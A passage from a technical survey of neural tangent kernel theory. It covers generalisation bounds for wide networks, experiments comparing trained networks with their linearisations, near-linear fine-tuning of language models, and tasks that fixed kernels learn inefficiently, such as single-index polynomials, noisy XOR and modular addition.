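Under the margin assumption, the required width is again polylogarithmic in $n$, but it includes a power of $1/\gamma_{\mathrm m}$ that grows with depth. With two hidden layers, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the factor $(6s)^{16}$ alone is above $10^{43}$. When labels are noisy and no weights reach zero loss, the theorem requires a width polynomial in $n$, of order $n^{3L+3}$, and yields an excess loss of order $1/\sqrt n$ after $\sqrt n$ steps.

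The sum of training losses is easy to compute. Taheri and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of width 500 on 12,000 FashionMNIST images and found that the formula based on this sum came close to the measured difference between test and training loss. They describe this as an approximation, not a verified bound, because nobody can check the width condition in general and they used a single training set. If $\beta_L$ were 1, a width of 500 would satisfy the condition only if weights with small training loss lay within 0.23 of the initial weights.

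Stability proofs of this kind need a second derivative, which the ReLU lacks, so Li, Lei and colleagues returned to Rademacher complexity in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025). They prove that every iterate stays close to a reference network with small loss, then bound the complexity of only the networks in that neighbourhood. Earlier bounds multiplied the norms of all the weight matrices, which gives a factor exponential in depth. To avoid this factor, Li and colleagues control the network on a fine grid of inputs and extend the estimate to the inputs in between. The grid has exponentially many points, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of their number. They find that near initialisation the output changes with the weights at a rate of at most order $L^2$, up to logarithms.

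The table compares the results under a margin assumption. Its last column sets $\gamma_{\mathrm m}=0.1$, $L=2$ where depth matters, $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$.

| Result | Network | Width, up to logarithms | Test bound, up to logarithms | Width before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu | Deep ReLU | $n^7\,\mathrm{poly}(L,1/\gamma_{\mathrm m})$ | $L/(\gamma_{\mathrm m}\sqrt n)$ | at least $10^{28}$ |
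| Ji and Telgarsky | Two-layer ReLU | $\gamma_{\mathrm m}^{-8}$ | $1/(\gamma_{\mathrm m}^2\sqrt n)$ | $10^8$ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Two-layer smooth | $\gamma_{\mathrm m}^{-4}$ | $1/(\gamma_{\mathrm m}^2n)$ | $10^4$ |
| Taheri and colleagues | Deep smooth | $\beta_L^2\gamma_{\mathrm m}^{-(6L+4)}$ | $e^{O(L)}/(\gamma_{\mathrm m}^2n)$ | $10^{16}$ |
| Li and colleagues | Deep ReLU | $L^{16}d\,\gamma_{\mathrm m}^{-8}$ | $L^6/(\gamma_{\mathrm m}^2n)$ | $7\times10^{14}$ |

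Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lei and others that also reaches $1/(\gamma_{\mathrm m}^2n)$ for two-layer ReLU networks, at a width of order $\gamma_{\mathrm m}^{-8}$.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that much narrower networks can achieve the same rate. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of width 128 on noisy 2-XOR data and found a test error of about $0.15\,d^2/n$, in line with the theory. In six dimensions, the proven lower bound on the margin is 1/360, and at that margin the factor $\gamma_{\mathrm m}^{-8}$ alone is about $3\times10^{20}$. But in six dimensions the dataset has only 64 distinct points, so the training and test inputs overlap heavily, and the agreement is weak evidence about larger problems.

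### Kernels along the training path

All the bounds so far keep the network near its initial weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, drop that restriction by following the kernel wherever training takes it. Write $\ell(\theta,z)$ for the loss on an example $z=(x,y)$. Under gradient flow on the average training loss, the chain rule gives, at any width,

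$$\ell(\theta_t,z)=\ell(\theta_0,z)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nP_t(z,z_i),\qquad P_t(z,z')=\int_0^t\nabla\ell(\theta_u,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_u,z')\,du.$$

$P_t$ is the loss path kernel. It compares the loss gradients of two examples and accumulates the result over the run. The identity looks like a kernel predictor, but the kernel depends on the training set, so the usual complexity bound for a fixed kernel does not apply. Chen and colleagues use the stability of gradient flow to show that two training sets drawn from the same distribution produce similar path kernels, which leaves a small enough class of functions for a Rademacher bound. For losses between 0 and 1 that change smoothly with the weights, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most

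$$\Gamma+\epsilon_t+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4n/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \Gamma=\frac2n\sqrt{\ell_n(\theta_0)-\ell_n(\theta_t)}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^t\|\nabla\ell(\theta_u,z_i)\|^2\,du}.$$

Computing $\Gamma$ requires the training loss at the start and end of the run and the squared gradient norm of every training example throughout it, but no test data. If the loss falls by 0.6 and the integral of the squared gradient norm over the run averages 50 per example, then $\Gamma$ is 0.17 for 4,000 examples. Examples that the network fits early contribute little afterwards because their gradients shrink.

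The bound does not contain the width, but its remainder $\epsilon_t$ limits the training time. For non-convex losses, $\epsilon_t$ is at most of order $\sqrt{t/n}$, with a better estimate of $e^{t/2}/n^{3/4}$ for very short runs, up to logarithms. If training time grows in proportion to $n$, the remainder no longer shrinks as the dataset grows.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 400 neurons on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. In their plots, $\Gamma$ rises and then levels off together with the measured difference between test and training loss, and both increase when they randomise more of the labels. An older bound based on the norms of the weight matrices gives 12,557 for the same network. However, the plots show only $\Gamma$. The full bound also includes $\epsilon_t$, whose constants are unspecified, and a last term that adds 0.13 at 99% confidence. They saw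 similar agreement for a standard residual network trained by stochastic gradient descent on all of CIFAR-10. For stochastic gradient descent, the remainder is of order $T/\sqrt n$, where $T$ is the number of batches in their continuous-time model, so with constants set to 1 it exceeds 1 after 224 batches. The experiments therefore give more support for using $\Gamma$ to track overfitting during training than for using the bound as a guarantee.

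In general, $\Gamma$ is known only after training. It can be estimated beforehand if the tangent kernel stays almost fixed, but that assumption again requires a wide network. Under it, Chen and colleagues bound $\Gamma$ for the square loss using the ratio of the largest to the smallest kernel eigenvalue. With labels $\pm1$ and zero initial output, their estimate approaches $\sqrt{2\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}}$ for long runs. This is never below 1.41, although the loss cannot exceed 1. A sharper calculation for a fixed kernel gives $\sqrt{K_{\max}\,y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$, where $K_{\max}$ is the largest diagonal entry of the kernel matrix $H$. Apart from constants, this is the bound that Arora and colleagues derived in 2019.

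## How real networks compare with their linearised versions

Most of the proofs require widths too large to build, so only experiments can show whether networks of ordinary size behave like their linearisations. Experiments can test whether the network's outputs stay close to the linearised model's throughout training, and whether the two models reach the same test error. Similar outputs on new inputs guarantee similar test errors, but the reverse does not hold, because two classifiers can both score 80% and make their mistakes on different images. The transfer theorems need the outputs to agree. Lee, Xiao and colleagues observed such agreement in 2019 for wide networks trained with small steps, but many experiments report only accuracy, which is easier to measure.

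### Raising the output scale on CIFAR-10

In 2019 Chizat and colleagues used output scale to push VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, into lazy training on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10. They subtracted the network's initial output, multiplied the difference by a constant $\alpha$, and rescaled the square loss as in their theorem, so that $\alpha=1$ is ordinary training. As they raised $\alpha$ to $10^7$ in factors of ten, test accuracy fell considerably and then levelled off. To check whether training was lazy, they measured the share of ReLU neurons that were active on the same inputs before and after training.

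To give the linearised models more capacity, they then multiplied the number of channels by eight in VGG-11 and by seven in a residual network. They trained both with the cross-entropy loss, once normally and once at $\alpha=10^7$.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
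| Wide residual network, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

In the linearised runs, 100% of neurons were unchanged, so these networks stayed close to their linearisations. Equally wide networks trained in the standard way had far lower test error. Even a tight bound on the linearised model's test error is therefore of little use for predicting the standard network's.

However, the differences of 28 and 34 points overstate how much accuracy is lost by fixing the kernel. A linearised network with many more weights than examples can normally fit any set of labels, yet these fitted at most 61% of the training set. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which leaves many directions too slow to fit in the time available. The linearised models' test accuracy therefore reflects unfinished training as well as the quality of the kernel. Chizat and colleagues also cite two other methods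 with fixed features that reached 82.3% and 84.2% without data augmentation.

### Solving the kernel regression exactly

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, avoided unfinished training by solving the infinite-width kernel regression directly, with a tuned ridge penalty. They used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and compared a fully connected network, with three layers of 2,048 neurons, and two convolutional networks, each with eight layers of 512 channels. The convolutional networks differed only in the step before the output, where one flattened its final feature map into a vector and the other averaged ("pooled") it over image positions. They trained the finite networks on the square loss with a small step size. The table gives test accuracies under the NTK scaling, where "centred" means that the initial output has been subtracted.

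| Architecture | Centred network | Centred linearised network | Average of 64 networks | Average of 64 linearised networks | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 51.7% | 52.1% | 58.1% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 58.1% | 58.9% | 71.3% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 81.7% | about 70% (underfitted) | 85.2% | – | 77.0% |

For fully connected networks, the infinite-width kernel is more accurate than a single finite network. Without centring, a single network scored 46.2%, 12 points below the kernel. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different initial weights closed the gap, so the single network lost accuracy mainly because of the random draw of its initial weights. A guarantee that covers only the infinite-width kernel would be too optimistic for such a network.

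The flattened convolutional network and its linearisation can reach similar accuracy while learning different functions. One centred network and its linearisation scored within a point of each other, but the averages over 64 networks were six points apart. Averaging removes most of the effect of the random draw, so the remaining gap probably comes from nonlinear training.

With pooling, even a single network outperforms the kernel. Lee and colleagues confirmed that poor conditioning can distort the comparison. After more than ten million steps, their linearised pooled network had a training accuracy below 90% and a test accuracy of about 70%, compared with a test accuracy of 77.0% for the exactly solved kernel. They cite a calculation that pooling worsens the conditioning by a factor equal to the number of pixels, here 1,024. In single-precision arithmetic, the pooled kernel fails at around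 10,000 examples because its smallest eigenvalues drop below the rounding noise. $\lambda_0$, which many of the guarantees divide by, can then no longer be computed reliably.

The size of the accuracy gap also depends on choices that have little to do with linearity. Whitening the images, which partly evens out the variance of different pixel patterns, raised the pooled kernel's accuracy to 83.2% and an uncentred pooled network's to 83.8%. Weight decay with early stopping raised the flattened network's accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, nine points above its kernel. But for a single fully connected network, neither weight decay nor a larger step size was enough to match the kernel's accuracy.

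### How the kernel changes during training

Tracking the kernel during training can show when a network departs from its linearisation, which final accuracy does not reveal. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores any overall growth. The kernel changed quickly during the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and then at a slow, steady rate. Keeping the step size constant gave the same pattern, so scheduled reductions in step size do not explain the slowdown.

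They then trained the full network up to some epoch, linearised it there and trained the linearised model from that point. Linearising after three or four epochs gave a third or less of the error from linearising at initialisation. After 30 to 90 epochs, the linearised model matched a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

This result needs careful reading, because a model linearised at epoch 60 starts with the same outputs and accuracy as the full network at that epoch. Fort and colleagues also chose the stopping point with the lowest test error. A fairer comparison continues training the full network from the same epoch with a very small step size. The full network then did better only if the switch to linearised or small-step training came in the first few epochs. With later switches, the two reached about the same error.

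The two models can still behave differently. Fort and colleagues trained a linearised version of a wide residual network, then copied its weights into the original network. The linearised model had learned to classify well, but the original network was no better with those weights than before. The weights had evidently moved too far for the linear approximation to hold.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, removed the inherited accuracy by extracting the kernel at different times during training and using it to fit a new model from zero output. They trained a small convolutional network on 64,000 images. For about 140 batches, or half an epoch, the network's test error matched that of the model with the initial kernel. The two then separated, and the test error of the extracted kernel began to fall along a straight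 line on logarithmic axes, keeping that slope until the network had fitted more than 95% of the training set.

Vyas and colleagues conclude that the kernel never enters a slower phase of learning. They also consider their data compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, and the choice of axes explains how both can be right. A straight line on logarithmic axes means that the error falls by the same percentage each time training time doubles. The kernel then improves by the same percentage between epochs 16 and 32 as between epochs 1 and 2, so its learning appears to slow sharply on ordinary axes.

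Later measurements confirm that the training procedure affects how the kernel changes. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied training at the edge of stability and found across several architectures that larger steps leave the final kernel better aligned with the training target. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that the kernel of a vision transformer settled within the first 50 to 200 epochs of an 800-epoch run. The kernel changed considerably before it settled, so this was not lazy training. The measurement covers only ten training points.

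A small distance from the kernel predictor can also be misleading. Minoza and colleagues found that a two-layer ReLU network approached its NTK predictor steadily as its width increased. Models with softmax attention were at almost zero distance from theirs, but only because their attention layer gave every input practically the same features, so these models and their kernel predictors both produced nearly the same output for all inputs.

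### Ranking tasks by difficulty

A kernel may predict which tasks are hard for a network even if it mispredicts the network's accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested this by keeping the CIFAR-10 images and changing their labels. In one series of tasks, each image's label was the sign of an eigenfunction of the network's initial kernel. Eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, which are harder for the linearised model to learn, were also harder for the full networks. A residual network took more steps to fit them, and its weights moved farther from their initial values.

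On these tasks the linearised models were more accurate than the networks, which is perhaps unsurprising because the labels were built from the kernel. In a second series, the label depended on which side of a hyperplane an input lay, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the initial kernel to predict which orientations of the hyperplane would be easy. The order of difficulty for the convolutional networks was again roughly as predicted, but this time the networks were clearly more accurate than their linearisations.

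Their measure of difficulty is the alignment between a target $f$ and the kernel,

$$A(f)=\mathbb E_{x,x'}\left[f(x)\,K_0(x,x')\,f(x')\right].$$

For labels of $\pm1$, the squared RKHS norm of the target is at least $1/A(f)$. Low alignment therefore implies a large norm, but the norm can also be large when alignment is high. For example, a target of mean square 1 might have 99% of its mean square along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.1 and the rest along one with eigenvalue $10^{-6}$. Its alignment is 0.099, which gives a lower bound of about 10 on the squared norm, while the actual value is about 10,010. Alignment can be a good guide to relative difficulty even when it doesn't give a useful bound on test error.

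Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that the kernel's alignment with the function being learned grew much more during training than its alignment with other functions. This helps the network fit its training labels quickly, but it can reduce its accuracy on new data. They trained a residual network on the 400th eigenfunction and compared linear models built from its initial and final kernels. The model with the final kernel fitted the training labels much faster, but its test accuracy was much lower and similar to that of the network itself.

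### Error and the size of the training set

The performance gap between networks and their linearised versions tends to widen with more data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and varied the number of training images. With few images, networks and linearised models performed similarly. With more images, the weights had to move farther, as the theory predicts, and some of the networks performed much better than their linearised versions.

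Comparisons at a single dataset size can depend on tuning, so Vyas and colleagues compared how quickly test error falls as the dataset grows. They used a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer and trained on up to several hundred thousand synthetic but realistic images of dogs and horses. In such experiments, classification error often falls roughly as $n^{-b}$, where $n$ is the dataset size and $b$ is a fitted exponent. The last column below is calculated from these exponents.

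| Model | Exponent $b$ | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10-fold |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26-fold |
| Initial kernel of the finite network | 0.185 | 42-fold |

All three models used the NTK scaling, the same optimiser and early stopping at the best point. The step size was small enough for the linearised network to converge, so the catapult effect does not explain the difference. The network kept its advantage at a tenth of the original step size (0.262), at three times the original step size (0.333) and with full-batch gradient descent (0.294).

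Width had little effect on the exponent, which was 0.276 for networks with 16 channels and 0.279 for those with 1,024, both well above the kernel's. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, however, the network's test error fell as it widened and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was stronger on a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with 1,000 training images, at widths up to 4,096. In these cases, the extra width that makes a kernel guarantee more accurate also makes the network worse. But Lee and colleagues found that most of their architectures improved steadily over the widths they tried, with the flattened convolutional network under the NTK scaling as the exception.

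Fixing the kernel after some training does not recover the network's exponent. Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images, then measured how each fixed kernel performed as the dataset grew. The exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097, respectively, although the second kernel performed better. Higher-order Taylor expansions around the initial weights also failed to match the networks, which counts against using a truncated neural tangent hierarchy to describe networks of practical width.

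If the exponents in the table continued to hold, a thousandfold increase in data would nearly double the ratio of the infinite-width kernel's error to the network's. Any guarantee for the network derived from the kernel's error would then get looser with more data, even if it predicted the kernel's error exactly. This is consistent with the transfer theorems, which require the width to grow with $n$, because Vyas and colleagues kept the width fixed. Their experiments also measure classification error on a few tasks over a limited range of dataset sizes, so they cannot test a minimax rate for squared error.

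### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on a new task, usually with much less data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that linearised networks often overestimate how much data a real network needs, but it cites evidence that language models are nearly linear during fine-tuning. One good reason to expect this is that the criterion $\kappa$ is proportional to the initial residual, so it is smaller when the model's outputs are already close to the new labels. Pretraining also aligns the kernel with the original task. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a similar new target then tends to have a small norm under the pretrained kernel, so a small change in the weights can represent it.

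The theory of test error also applies better to fine-tuning than to linearising halfway through an ordinary run, because a pretrained kernel is fixed before fine-tuning begins, while a kernel taken mid-run depends on the training labels. If the fine-tuning examples are independent of the pretraining data, a norm-based bound holds for the linearised model. Relating the actual network to its linearisation still requires new proofs, because the existing ones rely on random initial weights.

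*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi and colleagues, 2022) extended the infinite-width analysis to pretrained language models fine-tuned with prompts, which present the task as text for the model to complete. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a proof that such fine-tuning can follow a kernel under certain conditions, and describes a meaningful prompt as a critical condition. A good prompt probably helps because the pretrained model then gives reasonable answers from the start, which keeps the residual small. The 2026 paper adds that fine-tuning was not close to linear in some of the experiments by Malladi and colleagues.

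Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the linearisation gap directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weight matrices and adds a product of two narrow trainable matrices to each selected one. They penalised distance from the initial weights, with strength $\beta$, to try to keep training nearly linear. The table shows some of their results on SST-2, which involves classifying sentences as positive or negative.

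| Penalty $\beta$ | Distance moved by the weights | Output gap to the linearised model | Accuracy of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

They read the results as showing that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer together with little loss of accuracy, as long as it is not too strong. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A weak penalty increased the gap. The strongest penalty cut the distance moved by a factor of 8.6. With constant curvature, the Taylor remainder would then have shrunk about 74-fold, but the measured gap fell only by a factor of 1.6. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the gap also fell unevenly, from 1.47 without a penalty to 1.06 with the strongest one.

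Part of the gap may come from the two models training separately and ending up with different weights, rather than from curvature at the pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' bound allows for such differences. It stays positive even for a model that is exactly linear in its weights, and it grows with training time, unlike the uniform bound that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues proved for wide networks with the same kind of penalty. The comparison includes accuracy only for the fine-tuned model, so it does not establish whether the linearised model would have classified as well.

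The pretrained kernel still carried some information about task difficulty. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed it on 32 training examples per task, added a small constant to its eigenvalues and took the ratio of the largest to the smallest. When they trained the same layers and type of weights on four tasks, this condition number was 2,320, 451, 39 and 10, and accuracy was 73.3%, 83.6%, 88.2% and 89.5%, respectively. Four tasks are too few to separate the effect of the kernel from other differences between the datasets. The condition number was much less useful within a single task. On a set of restaurant and business reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which weights were trained, yet accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

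Researchers now apply the same assumption to larger models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) empirically checks laziness on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) builds a fine-tuning method on the linear approximation. The paper justifies the approximation partly by experiments on pretrained language models and partly by the 2019 theorem of Lee, Xiao and colleagues, which covers only wide networks with random initial weights.

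Another approach is to fine-tune the linearised model itself and use it for predictions. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists applications in continual learning, privacy-preserving updates and task arithmetic, which combines models by adding the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs. In a linearised model, adding weight changes adds the corresponding output changes exactly. Because the linearised model makes the predictions, there is no linearisation gap to bound, but the model still has to be tested to see whether it is accurate enough for the task.

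## What a fixed kernel cannot learn efficiently

If a wide network closely follows its kernel predictor, it shares the kernel's test error, however large that is. The experiments on images show that following the kernel can increase test error, but they don't show why. The reason is easier to find with a synthetic target that depends on a single hidden direction.

Suppose each input $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions and its label is $y=g(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is an unknown unit vector. The main example here is $g(z)=z^3-3z$, the third Hermite polynomial, which is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. Predicting $y$ requires finding the $d$ coordinates of $u$ and a function of one variable, so about $d$ examples should be enough, but a fixed kernel needs about $d^3$.

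### Why the kernel needs so many examples

The NTK of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating all the inputs together leaves it unchanged, so it does not favour $u$ over any other direction. On inputs of equal length, it has the same eigenvalue for every polynomial of degree $k$ that is uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. These polynomials form a space of about $d^k/k!$ dimensions. For $d=100$ and $k=3$, the exact dimension is 171,600.

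Simon and colleagues' conservation law limits the sum of the learnabilities of all the kernel's directions to at most $n$, the number of training examples. The 171,600 cubic directions are equally learnable by symmetry, so with 10,000 examples the kernel predictor recovers on average at most 5.8% of the cubic target. Its expected squared error is at least 89% of the error from predicting zero everywhere.

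*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved a sharper version for large $d$. With fewer than about $d^{\ell+1}$ examples, no rotation-invariant kernel method can do better than the best polynomial of degree $\ell$. This holds even if someone who knows the target chooses the kernel predictor's coefficients, so better regularisation cannot help. The result covers the kernels of fully connected networks of any depth, but not those of convolutional networks, which are not rotation-invariant.

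Narrow linearised networks have a similar problem even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues show that a linearised two-layer network with far fewer than $d^2$ neurons fits at most the quadratic part of a target and none of the cubic part.

They contrast this with a target that is a single neuron, $\sigma(u\cdot x)$. For suitable activations, gradient descent on one neuron learns it from about $d\log d$ examples, whereas a kernel's error stays above a positive constant when the number of examples is any fixed power of $d$. That constant can be small. For a tanh neuron, a linear function accounts for 93% of its mean square, so a kernel with more than about $d\log d$ examples leaves at most 7% of it unexplained.

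### Learning the direction in one step

A network can avoid learning over all $d^k$ dimensions by turning its neurons towards the hidden direction. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network does this for a large class of polynomials. Their theorem requires standard Gaussian inputs and a target $f_\rho$ of degree $k$ that depends on only $r$ directions. It also requires the target's average Hessian with respect to its inputs, $H=\mathbb E[\nabla^2f_\rho(x)]$, to have rank $r$, so that the range of $H$ contains every hidden direction.

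The algorithm trains the layers separately. It first subtracts the best linear fit from the labels, then takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay that exactly cancels the initial weights. To leading order, this step replaces each weight vector $w$ with a multiple of $Hw$, which lies in the space of hidden directions. The algorithm then draws new biases and trains only the output weights. This second stage is also a linear method, but its features depend on $r$ directions instead of $d$.

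The first step succeeds if the signal exceeds the sampling noise. A random weight vector of length one has a component of about $1/\sqrt d$ along a hidden direction, and estimating the gradient from $n$ examples adds noise of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The signal is larger once $n$ exceeds $d^2$. Including the second stage, the network needs about

$$d^2r+d\,r^k$$

examples, compared with $d^k$ for the kernel, and a width of only about $r^k$, if $H$ is well conditioned. Training the output layer on a new polynomial of the same hidden directions then takes about $r^k$ examples, whatever the value of $d$.

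The cubic Hermite target fails the Hessian condition because its second derivative, $6z$, averages to zero. Adding $z^2-1$ to the target makes it satisfy the condition. At $d=100$, the network then needs about $10^4$ examples and the kernel about $10^6$, ignoring constant factors. With between $d^2$ and $d^3$ examples, the kernel learns the added quadratic term but misses the cubic one, which accounts for three quarters of the target's mean square.

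Damian and colleagues also argue that their method needs the condition. Without it, some degree-$k$ targets with one hidden direction should take at least $d^{k/2}$ examples to learn for any algorithm that uses only correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs. The argument is heuristic because it replaces random sampling errors with worst-case errors of the same size.

### Using the same examples twice

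Ordinary gradient descent can overcome that barrier by reusing data. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of one hidden direction from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

If a neuron starts from zero weights and takes two gradient steps on the same example, the first step moves its weights to a multiple of $yx$. The gradient in the second step contains $y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$. Since $w\cdot x$ is now proportional to the label $y$, this term is $x$ multiplied by a nonlinear function of $y$, and a Taylor expansion of $\sigma'$ produces terms in $y^2$, $y^3$ and so on. For the cubic target, $y$ has zero correlation with $z^2-1$, but the average of $y^2(z^2-1)$ is 36, so the squared label contains second-order information that the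 original label lacks.

Two numbers measure how hard a target is for these methods. The information exponent is the lowest positive degree of any Hermite polynomial in the target. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that can be obtained by transforming the labels. For the cubic target, the information exponent is 3 but the generative exponent is 1, because the cubed label correlates with $z$ (the average of $y^3z$ is 324). For every polynomial, the generative exponent is at most 2. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) summarises the sample sizes for methods that use each example once, and the table compares these with the sample sizes for the kernel and for methods that reuse data.

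| Method for the target $z^3-3z$ | Examples needed | At $d=100$, before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, each example used once | $d^2$ | 10,000 |
| The same with a smoothed loss | $d^{3/2}$ | 1,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent with reused examples | $d$ | 100 |

Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network of 1,024 neurons on this target. When they reused the data, test error became low with a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, but when they used each example once, the neurons did not learn the direction even with on the order of $d^2$ examples. The theorem covers a modified procedure with polynomial activations that differ between neurons, so it does not directly apply to the ReLU experiment.

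When the target depends on several hidden directions, the hidden layer has to learn all of them. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that early training repeatedly multiplies each weight vector by a matrix computed from the data. This strengthens the hidden directions relative to the noise. Taking $T$ steps on the hidden layer therefore reduces the required number of examples from $d^2$ to about $d^{1+1/T}$. Too many steps turn all the neurons towards the strongest direction, and the network loses the others. The best $T$ is of order $\sqrt{\log d}$, so the exponent approaches 1 as $d$ grows.

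The exponent in the theorem approaches its limit slowly as the dimension grows. If the strongest direction has twice the eigenvalue of the weakest, the exponent is 1.78 at $d=100$ and 1.45 at $d=10^6$. The theorem also requires all the hidden directions to show up in second-order statistics of the labels after a transformation that depends on the loss. For a sum of fourth Hermite polynomials, the Huber loss provides such a transformation but the square loss does not.

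### A classification task

The kernel's disadvantage extends beyond squared error. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied the noisy 2-XOR data from the section on narrower networks. Two coordinates of each input determine its class, and the other $d-2$ are random signs. They proved that with fewer than about $d^2$ examples, every function in the span of the two-layer ReLU NTK at the training points misclassifies at least a constant fraction of new inputs. A network that minimises the logistic loss on $n$ examples, with a very weak penalty on its squared weights, has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so it needs only on the order of $d$ examples to reach a given error.

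Four neurons, one pointing each way along each of the two informative coordinates, are enough to separate the classes. The kernel instead spreads its weight over infinitely many random features and mostly fits noise in the other coordinates. Its margin on these data is of order $1/d$, so the best of the margin-based guarantees discussed earlier gives a test error of order $d^2/n$. A tighter analysis of the same kernel could not bring the sample size down to $d$, because the kernel needs about $d^2$ examples.

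The result for the network assumes that training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss. Wei and colleagues prove separately that a noisy form of gradient descent can find this minimum in polynomially many steps for infinitely wide two-layer networks. That theorem requires differentiable neurons, so it excludes the ReLU.

### Modular addition

Kernels can also miss structure other than a hidden direction. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies addition modulo $p$, a standard example of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training set. In the paper's regression version, the input is one of $p^3$ possible triples $(a,b,c)$, and the network has to indicate whether $a+b$ equals $c$ modulo $p$.

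The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its random initial weights and its kernel treat all symbols alike. The kernel therefore learns ordinary addition only as well as it learns any version with the symbols shuffled, and there are too many versions for combinations of $n$ kernel functions to approximate them all. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that when the kernel is trained on fewer than a constant fraction of all $p^3$ triples, its expected squared error is at least half the error from predicting zero.

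A two-layer network with quadratic activations can learn from far fewer examples. About $p^2$ suffice, up to logarithms, if the network fits the training set and its largest weight is close to the smallest possible. For $p=97$, that is 9,409 out of 912,673 triples, or about 1%. Gradient descent found such weights in experiments with a tiny penalty on the largest weight, but the theorem does not prove that it will.

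Their measurements of the empirical tangent kernel connect the two results. The kernel changed little while the network fitted the training data and by orders of magnitude more afterwards. Smaller initial weights shortened the delay between fitting and generalising, and could remove it. For this task, the early stopping that the transfer theorems rely on would end training before the network learned to add.

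In the classification version, the network predicts $c$ from $a$ and $b$, so there are $p^2$ possible inputs. The kernel again needs to train on a constant fraction of them to achieve a small squared error, while about $p^{5/3}$ are enough for a network with a near-maximal margin. These bounds are not fully comparable, because a classifier can have a large squared error and still predict the right class. It is not known whether the kernel's classification error must also be large.

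### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

Greater width does not by itself prevent a network from learning features. In the test described earlier, where Chizat and colleagues trained networks to imitate a small "teacher" network, extra width hurt only when the output was scaled by $1/\sqrt m$, not by $1/m$.

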